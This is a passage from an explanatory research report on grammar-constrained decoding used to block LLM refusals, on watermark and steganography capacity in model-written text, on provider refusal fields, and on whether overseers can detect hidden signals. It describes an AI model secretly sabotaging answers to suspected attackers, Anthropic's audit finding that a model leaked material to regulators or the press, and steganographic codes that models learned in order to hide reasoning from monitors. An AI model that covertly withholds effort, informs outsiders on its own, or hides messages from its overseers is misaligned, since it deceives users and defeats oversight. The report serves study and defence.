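With only 50 requests, each figure could easily be off by ten points or more, but the gap between 32% and 78% is too large to be chance. According to the researchers, the manipulated prompt prevents the recognisably harmful activations from forming, so the defence has nothing to act on, while the grammar holds the output to the attacker's format. On harmless templates, the defended model produced valid output about as often as the original.

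Honeypot training has not been tested against this kind of combined attack. It used plainly worded harmful requests, and a model has to recognise a request as harmful before it can choose the harmless program. A model might not recognise a disguised request as harmful, and then varying the honeypot code would not help, however much it varied. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* therefore also proposes a defence in the decoding software, using refusal tokens that no user's grammar could mask.

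## Measurements of hidden signals in model-written text and code

A model that writes honeypot code withholds the malware but alerts nobody. To alert an outside reader, it also has to hide a signal in the output. An undetectable signal can hold no more bits than the entropy of the model's choices. Research on watermarking and steganography has measured how much of that capacity a signal can use in practice. Watermarking marks a text so that software with a secret key can recognise it later, and steganography hides a whole message in the text.

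### A watermark as a one-bit message

A watermark that carries no message beyond its own presence is usually called a zero-bit watermark, as in *TimeMark* (2026). Checking for one shows only whether the text is marked. If a provider marked only refusals, finding the mark would mean that the model had refused.

In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the most widely studied method. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key. The software then adds a fixed bonus to the raw score of every green token. To check a text, a detector repeats the splits and counts the green tokens. The detector needs the key but not the model or the prompt.

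If the green list holds a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary and $g$ of the $T$ tokens in a text are green, the detector computes

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. With $\gamma = 1/2$, an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains about 100 green ones, give or take 7. If the bonus raises the share of green tokens to 60%, a marked text of the same length contains about 120, and $z$ is 20/7.07, or about 2.8.

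| Text | Green tokens | z | Chance that an unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 free tokens | 120 of 200 | 2.8 | 1 in 350 |
| 800 free tokens | 480 of 800 | 5.7 | 1 in 100 million |
| 40 free and 160 fixed tokens, counting only the free ones | 24 of 40 | 1.3 | 1 in 7 |
| The same text, counting every token | 104 of 200 | 0.6 | 1 in 3 |

Quadrupling the text doubles $z$, because the surplus grows in proportion to $T$ while the chance variation grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. The last two rows resemble rigid code, where syntax fixes most tokens, so the bonus can't change them.

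Few tokens are completely fixed, but a token the model is confident about carries almost as little signal. A bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a green token by 1.5, which raises its probability from 50% to 60% if green and red tokens would normally be equally likely. If the model is instead 99% sure of one token, and the only rival is on the other list, the same bonus raises the chance of a green token from 50% to just 50.4%, averaged over the two ways the split can fall.

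A detector does better on code if it can tell which tokens were free. SWEET, an early code watermark from 2024, ignores tokens with low entropy. Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, use the programming language's grammar instead. They found that names and literal values have consistently higher entropy than keywords, operators and brackets, so their method gives names and values a larger bonus and more weight in detection. In the example with 40 free tokens, tripling the weight of those tokens would raise $z$ from 0.6 to 1.05. In tests on Python, Java and Go, the method had the best balance between working code and detectable marks among the methods compared. It also withholds the bonus from any token that would break the syntax but, unlike constrained decoding, doesn't forbid those tokens.

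### Detection in prose and in code

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) concluded that watermarks for language models seemed reliable and practical overall, but left open how to adapt them to mathematics and code, where outputs are structured and verifiable. The main obstacle is low entropy. *WaterMod* (2025) averaged entropy over every token that models generated for several tasks and found it consistently lower for mathematics and code than for ordinary language.

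*Disappearing Ink* (2025) measured how well detectors identify marked code. It reports AUROC, the probability that a random marked program scores higher than a random unmarked one, where 0.5 is random guessing. With suitable settings, AUROC for a LLaMA model's code exceeded 0.9 on all four sets of programming tasks, while the model kept at least 80% of its usual performance. For DeepSeek-Coder, AUROC reached only about 0.8.

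These figures are low for a signal that has to be detected from a single program. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to an average $z$ of about 1.2 for marked programs, close to the rigid code in the table. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked programs would catch only about 13% of the marked ones. At an AUROC of 0.9, it would catch about 30%. A provider could still pool evidence from many programs written for the same attacker.

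Lower temperatures improved the code in these tests but sharply reduced detection, so an attacker who wants working malware already has a reason to choose a setting that weakens the mark. An attacker can also easily strip the comments, which leaves the program working as before. Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *CODE ACROSTIC* that this makes existing code watermarks much less effective. Their method uses a list of cue words to find the less predictable parts of the code and puts the mark there. An output grammar that bans comments would prevent the model from putting any of the mark in comments in the first place.

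Better scoring can recover some of the loss. The green-list method scores each token as either green or red. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) proves that, when entropy is low, a detector's power depends on the tail of the distribution that token scores are drawn from. Occasional very high scores give more weight to the few tokens the model can choose freely.

### Why an undetectable watermark needs entropy

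The green-list bonus changes the model's probabilities, so someone without the key might notice it after collecting enough text. In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir described a watermark that is practically impossible to detect without the key, but it works only when the text contains enough entropy.

A short calculation shows why any such watermark has this limit. Suppose that, without a watermark, the model would write a certain program with probability $p$. To stay undetectable, the watermarked software has to write it equally often, averaged over all possible keys. But a person might also write the same program by hand, so the detector should flag it under no more than, say, one key in a million. The software can therefore write the program *and* have the detector recognise it with a probability of at most one in a million. As a share of all the times the software writes it,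 that is at most

$$\frac{1/1{,}000{,}000}{p}$$

The detector can recognise every marked copy only if $p$ is at most one in a million, which means $\log_2(1/p)$ must be at least about 20 bits. The average of $\log_2(1/p)$ over a model's outputs is their entropy. If a model answers with an empty program like GPT-5's `pass` half the time, an undetectable watermark could identify at most two in a million of those answers. Varied honeypot code has higher entropy, which leaves far more room for a mark.

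### How many bits per token?

Steganography software can send a longer message, such as a case number or the reason for a refusal. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, give an example with a 16-bit message, treated as the number 20,219 in a range from 0 to 65,536. The software divides this range among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A token with a probability of 65% gets the part from 0 to 42,598. Because 20,219 lies in that part, the software writes that token. It then divides that part among the candidates for the next token, and continues until the range identifies a single number. The receiver recomputes the same divisions to find the message. At each step the software also shifts the number by an amount that depends on the secret key, so every token appears exactly as often as the model would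 have chosen it.

The method in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) keeps a list of up to about a million candidate messages. The software uses random numbers derived from the key to assign each candidate a token, in proportion to the model's probabilities. It writes the token assigned to the true message, and the receiver crosses out every candidate with a different token. A token with a probability of 1/4 eliminates about three quarters of the list and so conveys 2 bits. The software then extends each surviving candidate by a 0 and by a 1, and repeats the process.

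Researchers compare such methods by the share of the available entropy they use. For a message of $|m|$ bits in a text of $T$ tokens, *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) defines it as

$$\frac{|m|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the choice of token $t$. The following results are for the full vocabulary at a temperature of 1:

| Study | Model | Task | Bits per token | Entropy used |
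|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Murawaki | GPT-2 | Continue web text | 5.93 | 100% |
| Yan and Murawaki | OPT-1.3b | Continue web text | 4.70 | 101% |
| Yan and Murawaki | Llama-2-7b | Continue web text | 3.57 | 101% |
| Pang and Bai | Qwen2 | Follow user instructions | 1.60 | 99% |
| Pang and Bai | Mistral v0.3 | Follow user instructions | 0.79 | 98% |
| Pang and Bai | Llama3 | Follow user instructions | 0.67 | 99% |

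Values above 100% come from chance variation in a limited number of texts. Earlier methods wasted much more of the entropy. In Pang and Bai's tests on Llama3, the basic versions of two of them, Meteor and Discop, used only about half. The newest methods use almost all of it, so the rate now depends mainly on how predictable the model's output is.

Llama-2-7b carried five times as many bits per token as Llama3. The two models differ, but the difference in task probably explains much of the gap. Ten words from a web page can continue in many ways, while instructions usually leave a model with fewer likely choices for the next token. An attacker also gives instructions, so the lower rates are the better guide. A 30-bit signal would take about 45 tokens at Llama3's rate and about 8 at Llama-2-7b's.

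Software can exceed these rates if it stops imitating the model exactly. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*, report three times the payload of mainstream methods. When the model is uncertain enough, their software uses three bits of the encrypted message to pick one of the eight most likely tokens by rank. The eighth most likely token then appears as often as the first. At the lowest uncertainty they accept, the resulting distribution diverges from the model's by 1.2 bits, even ignoring all tokens outside the top eight. An attacker who can compute the model's probabilities would probably notice the difference within a few dozen tokens.

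### One text, several token sequences

A receiver who splits a text into tokens differently from the sender loses the rest of the hidden message, as in the earlier "mistrust" example. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) measured how often such mismatches occur. In 200-token texts from Llama-2-7b, about 0.2% of tokens were inconsistent, but 33.6% of the texts contained at least one. The share of affected texts rose from 3.9% at 25 tokens to 53.0% at 400. Without a remedy, about 10% of 128-bit messages failed with this model, and 5% to 7% failed with a Japanese and a Chinese model. A lower embedding rate makes the problem worse because the same message needs a longer text.

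The failures are also hard to notice. Jiang (2026), in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, tested 1,800 texts without a remedy and lost 162 messages. In 133 of those cases, the receiver got wrong bits instead of an error. A provider relying on such a signal would need a built-in check, or it might mistake a refusal for something else. Watermarks are less affected because each green list depends only on the previous token, so a wrong split changes the count in only a few places.

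Several remedies guarantee correct decoding without changing the model's probabilities. Jiang compared them on Llama-3.1-8B, which continued English web text with its full vocabulary at a temperature of 1:

| Method | Bits per token | Entropy used | Model runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 3.79 | 98.5% | 1 |
| SyncPool | 0.52 | 13.3% | 1 |
| Feng and colleagues | 3.79 | 97.9% | more than 4 |
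| Jiang | 3.52 | 91.0% | 1 |

SyncPool puts tokens into the same group if one is the beginning of another. The message determines only the group, and the shared key determines the token within it. This works badly with a full vocabulary, because a single space is the beginning of nearly every English word token. The largest group then held 88% of the probability on average, leaving little capacity for the message. Feng and colleagues avoid most of this loss by following several possible token sequences at once, which requires extra model runs.

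The key has a smaller role in Jiang's method. After "I'll call you this", the next token might be "week" or "weekend". The key determines in advance whether a token that starts with "week" ends there, and the message determines the remaining choices. Jiang proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable for any method that never fails, preserves the probabilities of every possible model and follows only one token sequence. In English, Chinese and Japanese text, the loss was between 7.0% and 9.0% of the entropy.

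An output grammar could make the loss much larger. If the only valid tokens at some step are runs of one, two and four spaces, each shorter run is a prefix of the longer ones, so by Jiang's theorem such a method can encode no bits at that step. OpenAI's number-only template may have a milder version of this problem, since many vocabularies contain multi-digit tokens that begin with shorter number tokens.

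### What the channel allows and what a model can do

In all of these experiments, a program separate from the language model hides the signal. The model supplies probabilities without receiving the secret message, and the program picks tokens to match that message. Pang and Bai describe their method as a direct replacement for the usual random sampling. Watermarking software likewise adds its bonus after the model has computed its scores.

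The measured rates therefore show how much hidden information a text can carry when the sender controls the sampler, but not what a model can do unaided. To signal a refusal, a model would have to recognise the request as harmful, apply a code it learned in training and shift its token scores accordingly, while the attacker's software draws the tokens.

*Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) describes a scheme closer to this situation, in which a language model encodes bits through its choice of words. The model rewrites each sentence of a text so that it evokes one of eight colours without naming it. To encode red, it changes "months of effort" to "months of bloodshed and effort". A second model identifies the colour each sentence evokes, which recovers 3 bits per sentence, so a 30-bit signal takes ten sentences. The scheme doesn't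 require control of the sampler, but it gives the model explicit instructions, a finished text to rewrite and the bits to hide. A model facing an attacker would have none of these in its prompt.

A brief search found no study that measured watermark detection or embedding rates under an imposed grammar, and none that measured detection in structured data such as JSON. Results for ordinary code may not apply in these cases, because a grammar can change entropy in either direction. It tends to lower entropy by removing options, but it can raise entropy if it removes a near-certain refusal, as in the first section's three-token example.

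Researchers could easily measure the channel by running a model on harmful requests under a Python grammar and adding up the entropy of the renormalised probabilities at every step. To learn how much of that entropy a model can use, they would have to train one to signal and then let someone else control the grammar, the temperature and the sampler.

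## What AI companies' interfaces and written rules provide for refusal

A model that may write only a number can still refuse in plain English if the provider gives it another place to write. Besides the answer, each response from a hosted service has labelled fields that the caller's software can read, such as the name of the model and the reason the text ended. If the output grammar governs only the answer, another field can hold the refusal. The model then needs no secret code, and the provider has a record of the refusal because the provider's own software fills in the field.

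### Refusal fields and stop codes

Since 2024, OpenAI has provided a separate response field, called `refusal`, for refusals when the caller sets a template for the output. OpenAI explains in its current guide that the field is separate because a refusal "does not necessarily follow the schema" (the caller's template). A program that finds text in this field can show it to the user instead of looking for the requested data.

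Anthropic returns a stop code, a short label for why a response ended. If a Claude model refuses for safety reasons, the code is `refusal`, and the refusal message takes precedence over the template. Anthropic has had this rule since it introduced templates in November 2025. The response still counts as a success, so a program that checks only for errors will miss the refusal.

Google's Gemini service also has stop codes, including `SAFETY`, for content that may violate Google's safety policies, and `BLOCKLIST`, for content with a term from a configured list. When a filter blocks a response, Google leaves the answer field empty. When it rejects the prompt itself, Google gives the reason in a different field, according to its *Safety and content filters*.

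### Did the model refuse, or did a classifier stop it?

These fields can report that the language model declined or that a safety classifier, a separate program that detects dangerous content, stopped the exchange. The model declines by generating tokens, which a mask can block. Masking doesn't affect the classifier, because the classifier doesn't write the answer, but the classifier can stop only content it recognises as dangerous.

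OpenAI has a separate code, `content_filter`, for an answer that the service halted because it contained restricted material. The source of the `refusal` field is less clear, because OpenAI's main text attributes it to the model, while a comment in the sample code attributes it to "the OpenAI safety system".

Anthropic's pages give conflicting explanations of the code `refusal`. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, it means that a classifier intervened, and a refusal by the model itself arrives as standard text. *Stop reasons and fallback* also attributes the code to classifiers. But Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide on Anthropic's site, state that refusals by classifiers and by the model itself both return the code.

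| Company | Refusal by the model | Stop by a filter or classifier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Text in the field `refusal` | Code `content_filter`; the answer may be partial |
| Anthropic | Standard text or the code `refusal` (its pages differ) | Code `refusal`, usually with a policy category |
| Google | A brief search found no separate field | Codes such as `SAFETY`; the answer field stays empty |

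If a Claude model's own refusals are standard text, the output grammar presumably governs them, and only the classifier can refuse outside the grammar. If they return the refusal stop code, the model can signal refusal under any template. A developer could test this by sending a request that the model declines but no classifier flags, with and without a template, and comparing the stop codes.

A classifier's stop also gives the attacker information. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the response usually names a policy area, such as `cyber` for malware or `bio` for dangerous laboratory methods. The caller can often still get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model, and the service can do this automatically. Anthropic matches each model's safeguards to its capability, so a less capable model may answer a request that a stronger one declined.

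The classifier may also stop a response too late, after the caller has received part of it. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial response, but an attacker would keep it.

Every refused request counts against the caller's rate limits. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, even when they arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. These charges apply to refusals about biology but not to those about malware.

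### An apology in a text field, a zero in a number field

A refusal field helps only if refusals end up in it. In *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that the field stayed empty even when the model apologised. Another participant tried GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. Without a template, the model wrote "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" as its answer and left the refusal field empty. With a template that had a text field, it put the apology there. With a template that allowed only a whole number called `word_count`, it returned 0 and again left the refusal field empty.

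The participant later got the field to work with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and a template for a population figure. When the participant asked for help with a murder, the model returned a one-sentence refusal in that field and no number.

These are anecdotes from a few posts about old models, and nobody counted how often each outcome occurred. The zero is the most worrying outcome because a program that stores word counts would accept it, and nobody reading the database later could tell whether it meant a refusal, a misunderstanding or an actual count of zero.

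OpenAI also warns that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the template's fields, because it always tries to fit the template. The company suggests instructing the model to return empty values or a specific sentence in such cases. These are reserved values, as discussed in the first theory section. But the caller writes the instructions, so an attacker would leave this one out.

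### What an attacker can express in a template

The template language also limits the attacker. Anthropic's output templates accept only JSON, so a program has to go inside a text field. The service doesn't support a maximum text length, so a text field with no other restriction always has room for a sentence of refusal. The attacker can add a pattern that the text must match, but Anthropic's patterns don't support lookahead, the usual way to ban a word. Banning a word without lookahead requires a long pattern, and the service may reject complicated patterns. Replacing the text field with a number or a list of permitted values is easier and prevents a written refusal, but it also leaves no room for malware.

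Even a fixed value may vary in capitalization. Anthropic warns that a Claude model may change the capitalization of a listed value, typically at the start of a word that follows a space. A fixed three-word phrase could then appear in four forms, enough to carry 2 bits of information in a template that seems to allow none. Nothing suggests that Claude models communicate this way, and an attacker can remove the variation by converting the output to lower case.

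### Openings and tool calls that callers can no longer force

Callers could once write the beginning of a Claude model's answer and have the model continue it, a technique called prefilling. In 2025 Anthropic recommended it for skipping preambles and enforcing formats such as JSON. It can also make a model skip a refusal, as Qi and colleagues' experiment with supplied openings showed.

Unlike earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 does not let the public prefill its responses with unfinished openings, according to its system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects them with an error. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic kept prefilling available to the AI model it used to test for misbehaviour. It told the scoring model not to count the resulting behaviour as real-world misuse, since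 no outside user could reproduce it. The restriction makes misuse harder, but that doesn't by itself show that Anthropic introduced it for safety.

Anthropic still uses a related technique within its own service. If a classifier stops a streamed answer midway and the caller has turned on automatic retries, a second model continues from the partial text. The caller doesn't write that text, but it may be the beginning of a harmful answer.

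Anthropic has also restricted forced tool calls. A tool is a function in the caller's software, such as a weather lookup, which the model can request by writing the function's inputs in JSON. Claude Fable 5 let callers force such a request, which prevented the model from replying in words. Its successor, Fable 5.1, returns an error if they try, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Fable 5.2 also returns an error, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that Opus 5.5 does too.

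Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* gives a practical reason. The model always generates working text in a thinking stage before it answers, and a forced tool call would skip that stage. The model would then write its working into the tool's inputs, which would make them worse.

A model that is free to choose whether to call a tool can refuse in words instead. But an attacker can switch to a template for the answer itself, which Anthropic recommends to callers who need a guaranteed format. The template can begin with a required field that holds a fixed value, which may have some of the same effect as writing the opening of the model's answer for it.

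### Thinking that the grammar does not govern

Anthropic's grammars don't apply to thinking, and callers can't turn thinking off on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. A model can therefore usually think without format constraints, which gives it a chance to recognise a harmful request and plan a response that the template permits. Thinking probably helps models resist harmful requests. In tests of Opus 4.6, which allowed callers to disable extended thinking, Anthropic found that disabling it made the model more likely to comply with such requests.

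Thinking also changes who can read a refusal. The theory sections assumed that the attacker reads everything, but by default the caller receives thinking blocks with their text removed, and a template with a field for the model's reasoning may itself trigger a refusal. So a model could state in its thinking, in plain English, that it is refusing and will write harmless code. The provider could read this even if the attacker couldn't, so the model wouldn't need a hidden signal.

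One weakness is that callers can request a summary of the thinking, which might mention the plan. Another is that someone at the provider, or a monitoring program, has to check the thinking. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5.2, which leaves some time to do so.

### Refusal tokens that no grammar can mask

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who tested the defence called circuit breakers, also proposed a change to the decoding software: reserve certain tokens for refusal and never let a user's grammar mask them. Suppose the vocabulary contains one such token, $r$. The set of valid tokens at step $t$ becomes

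$$A'_t = A_t \cup \{r\}$$

where $A_t$ contains the tokens that the caller's grammar permits. The developer trains the model to give $r$ a high probability whenever it would otherwise decline in words. If the software draws $r$, it ends the answer and reports a refusal in a separate field.

If training moves the 95% chance of refusal in the first section's example to the token $r$, masking leaves the distribution unchanged at 95% for $r$, 4% for "import" and 1% for "def". The token also lets a model stop partway through a template, before it has filled the required fields.

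Because $r$ is valid at every step, small probabilities add up. If the model gives it probability $q$ at each of $n$ tokens, the chance of a refusal somewhere in the answer is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1%, a harmful program of 300 tokens has a 95% chance of ending in a refusal. But if $q$ is only 0.01% on honest requests, nearly one in ten 1,000-token programs written for those requests will also end in a refusal. The software could avoid this by ignoring $r$ below some minimum probability, or by allowing it only at certain points.

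The provider would also have to stop callers from suppressing $r$ through other settings. A hosted service can do this. Fable 5.2, for example, already rejects some values of temperature and similar settings. OpenAI's refusal field could work this way, though GPT-5 still produced harmful code under a Python grammar in about half of the tests described earlier.

An attacker who runs the decoder can delete the exception that protects the refusal token $r$, and the mask then removes $r$ along with every other refusal. A protected refusal token therefore can't replace honeypot training for a model with published weights.

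### What the companies' written rules ask for

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 lets Claude decline all or part of a task without giving reasons, but requires it to be open about declining. Claude would be dishonest if it deliberately delivered weaker work while implying that the work was its best. The constitution also says Claude should not secretly withhold effort, so that people can oversee AI systems.

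The same document assumes that Claude can always refuse. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons, and says that Claude can always obey all of them at once by doing nothing or explaining its objection. An output grammar can prevent the explanation, and a template with required fields can also prevent Claude from doing nothing. When every permitted answer is harmful, the model can't obey the prohibitions through its choice of words, so the provider has to guarantee a way to refuse.

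Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model that declines some or all of a task should likewise be transparent about not helping. Also under the spec, a safe partial answer, such as general information about a danger without usable instructions, is often better than a flat refusal. A template with several fields could hold a partial answer, with the harmless fields filled in and the others empty. But the caller decides whether fields may be empty and whether the template has room for an explanation.

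Anthropic's tests are consistent with its constitution. In its audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic scored the model for intentionally deceiving users and for any inclination to sabotage their work, so writing subtly broken code would probably count against it.

The audit also found that the model leaked confidential material to regulators or the press at a low but persistent rate in simulations where large organisations were concealing serious harm, such as the contamination of a public water supply. Anthropic calls this "unintended behavior". A hidden message to a security company would raise a similar objection, because the model would be deciding on its own to inform an outsider. Reporting a refusal to the provider through a documented field doesn't have this problem.

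### Should a model spoil an answer in secret?

There are two arguments for secretly spoiling the output. First, an attacker who has excluded every honest refusal can hardly complain of not receiving one, just as someone who makes a prisoner write "I am being treated well" has little claim to be told the truth. Second, an open refusal in a comment or a `pass` statement shows the attacker exactly what to ban next, while a program that looks right and fails doesn't show them what to change.

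This argument is convincing only if the person is an attacker. Most people who use output grammars only want a file their software can read. They don't know that they have prevented a refusal, and they trust the output.

Honest users may also make up most of the people a model suspects. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and the model spoils its answers to 90% of malicious requests and to one in a thousand honest ones. For every 10,000 requests, it then spoils about one answer to a malicious request and ten to honest ones, so more than 90% of the spoiled answers go to honest users.

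The numbers are invented, but Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that harmless technical work sometimes triggers Fable 5's safeguards, which they call deliberately conservative. Anthropic charges for early refusals only in areas where it measures few false positives. Malware isn't one of those areas, which suggests that it is a difficult category.

An open refusal delays a wrongly suspected user by a few minutes, since they can reword the request or try another model. A secretly sabotaged answer can do them much more harm. For example, a security engineer who asks for a scanner and gets one that silently skips half the network may believe that the network is safe.

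Secrecy also affects people the model never suspects. If a model sometimes breaks code on purpose, any bug in its code could be deliberate. When a model fails a dangerous task, testers may not know whether it was unable to do the task or chose not to. Training a model to deceive suspected attackers might also lead it to deceive other people, though the experiments described here did not test this.

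Honeypot code is less deceptive than hidden sabotage, so it is much easier to reconcile with the companies' rules, especially if the model uses it only when it can't refuse in words. A sorting routine sent in reply to a request for ransomware is plainly not what the person asked for, whereas malware with a subtle fault is meant to pass as the real thing.

A developer could also announce that the model may return unrelated harmless code when a grammar blocks refusal. Honest users would then know to check what they receive, and the developer would not be deceiving them about how the model behaves. Attackers would know too, but this would weaken the defence only a little if the harmless code is varied enough to be hard to ban. Announcing a defence based on subtle faults would weaken it more, because attackers who expected the faults would test every program.

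## The reverse question: can overseers detect a model's hidden signals?

A model that can hide a refusal from an attacker could also hide information from its overseers, the people who check its output for hidden signals, such as the provider or an outside safety team. Overseers worry that a model might pass information to another model, or to itself in the working text it writes before an answer.

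Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo a simple code of this kind without giving it any control over the sampler. They trained it to give political answers that matched the user's views. The user's biography revealed those views only through a puzzle about a past US election, so the model needed an intermediate step to work them out. They assigned a different opening sentence to each of the 18 possible elections and trained the model to begin with the right one. The opening looked like padding but carried about 4 bits of information, and it helped the model match the user's views more often than a model that answered directly. A random opening gave no improvement over answering directly. In two of six training runs, the model failed to learn the code properly.

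An overseer who wants to catch such codes has the warden's job in the prisoners' problem.

### The best that any detector can do

A detector can raise a false alarm on innocent text, with probability $\alpha$, or miss a real signal, with probability $\beta$. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, derives a limit on both from the divergence between innocent and signalling text. The detector computes its verdict from the text, and no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart than they already were. The verdicts therefore can't diverge more than the texts do. Innocent text sets off the alarm with probability $\alpha$ and signalling text with probability $1-\beta$, so

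$$\alpha \log_2 \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D(P_C \,\|\, P_S)$$

If the detector never raises a false alarm, $\alpha$ is 0 and the left side shrinks to $\log_2(1/\beta)$. When the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ bits, this gives

$$\beta \ge 2^{-\varepsilon}$$

At a divergence of 0.1 bits over a whole message, $2^{-0.1}$ is about 0.933, so the detector misses at least 93% of signals. Allowing some false alarms helps only a little:

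| False alarms | Most signals it can catch at 0.1 bits | Most signals it can catch at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | 50% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 53% |
| 5% | 17% | 60% |

Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high. If one message in 10,000 contains a signal with a divergence of 0.1 bits, this detector raises about a thousand false alarms for every signal it catches. Cachin notes that outside rules might forbid the warden from raising any false alarms, to protect innocent people.

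Examining many messages together helps much more, because divergence adds up across independent messages. At 0.1 bits per message, the minimum miss rate without false alarms is 93% for one message, 50% for ten, and 0.1% for a hundred. For any fixed rate of false alarms, the best detector's miss rate shrinks at about this pace once there are many messages.

### Why the overseer doesn't know what innocent text looks like

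Cachin assumes that everyone knows both distributions. An overseer of a language model usually knows neither, and so does worse than the table suggests.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that an overseer needs innocent examples to learn what innocent reasoning looks like, but can't pick them out without already having a way to recognise hidden signals. Text from a different model is a poor substitute, because normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods. OpenAI's o3, for example, sometimes used strange words in its reasoning, and it is unclear whether they were a code or a harmless quirk. Looking for odd text can therefore flag harmless reasoning, and it can also miss hidden signals that look normal.

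An overseer can detect tampering with the sampler by comparing the text with the model's own probabilities, which the software computes exactly for every token. This check fails if the model itself has learned to signal, because the signal is already in those probabilities and any text sampled from them will match. The overseer would need the probabilities of the same model without the learned signalling, and such a model may not exist.

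### Comparing readers who can and cannot decode

Anwar and colleagues avoid the cover distribution by asking how useful a text is to different readers. A receiver is a reader who may know the code, and a sentinel is a similarly capable reader who doesn't. Both answer the same questions, first without the text and then with it. The steganographic gap is

$$\Delta = (\text{receiver's gain from the text}) - (\text{sentinel's gain from the text})$$

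In one experiment, a model learned to track a series of coin flips in code words, with "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A model given none of the code words' meanings gained about 4 points, and one given half of them gained 37.

Another experiment used invented loan applications in which the right decision depended only on the applicant's nationality, though finances predicted it about 70% of the time. The researchers trained a model to hide the nationality in a summary, using one of six codes such as capital letters in the headings. A receiver trained on the code made the right decision every time. A sentinel trained on ordinary summaries was right between 48% and 74% of the time. The gap ranged from 27 to 52 points.

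The method can in principle expose even a perfectly secure signal, because it examines what readers do with the text rather than the text's statistics. It also suits short messages, since a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it changes a decision.

But the overseer has to choose the right question in advance. When the researchers scrambled the words in some reasoning but left the numbers unchanged, the gap was near zero for questions about the mathematics but large for the question of whether the text mentioned being tested. A sentinel can also fail for reasons unrelated to secrecy. With the capital-letter code, the unfamiliar style of the summaries lowered the sentinel's accuracy. After the sentinel rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would cut the gap from 52 points to 35.

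The larger difficulty is finding a receiver to test. When a model writes coded reasoning for its own use, the overseer can test that model, though the model might deliberately do badly. The overseer has no one to test if the model is signaling to an unknown partner. An attacker looking for a signal meant for the provider would have the same problem.

### Looking for added complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, $K$, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A page filled with one letter has low complexity, and a page of random letters has high complexity. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, by Andrii Shportko, presents a theorem that hiding a payload $P$ in a text $M_1$ without changing its meaning must produce a more complex text $M_2$:

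$$K(M_2) \ge K(M_1) + K(P) - O(\log n)$$

Here $n$ is the combined length of the two texts, and the last term is a small correction. If this held in general, every sizeable hidden message would leave a trace.

But the proof has a gap. It treats two texts as having the same meaning if a short program can reconstruct each from some common description $S$. It then assumes that a short program can also recover $S$ from $M_2$, which doesn't follow, because $S$ may contain much more than $M_2$. Any two texts meet this definition, because $S$ can simply list both. An encoder could therefore throw away $M_1$, send only $P$, and still count as preserving the meaning. Its output would have complexity $K(P)$, without the $K(M_1)$ term in the theorem.

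The inequality holds if the reader can recover both the payload and the original text from $M_2$, but hidden messages rarely require this. The perfectly secure methods described earlier replace the sampler's random choices with encrypted bits that look equally random, so the text needn't become more complex.

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general, so Shportko tested a substitute based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. This substitute, the Binoculars score, compares a text's perplexity with a baseline computed from two related models. For 300 short passages containing the colour code described earlier, the average score fell from 1.65 to 1.34 after a model rewrote them to remove the code. This drop is far larger than chance would normally produce (paired t-test, $t = 5.11$).

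This is weak evidence that an overseer could detect the code. The test didn't compare the encoded passages with the originals, so it can't show that encoding raised the score. Rewriting by a language model may alone lower the score. Only 63.3% of the pairs moved in the predicted direction, and about 50% would by chance. An overseer would also have to judge single texts instead of pairs, and the two averages are only about 0.3 standard deviations apart.

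### Watching groups of agents

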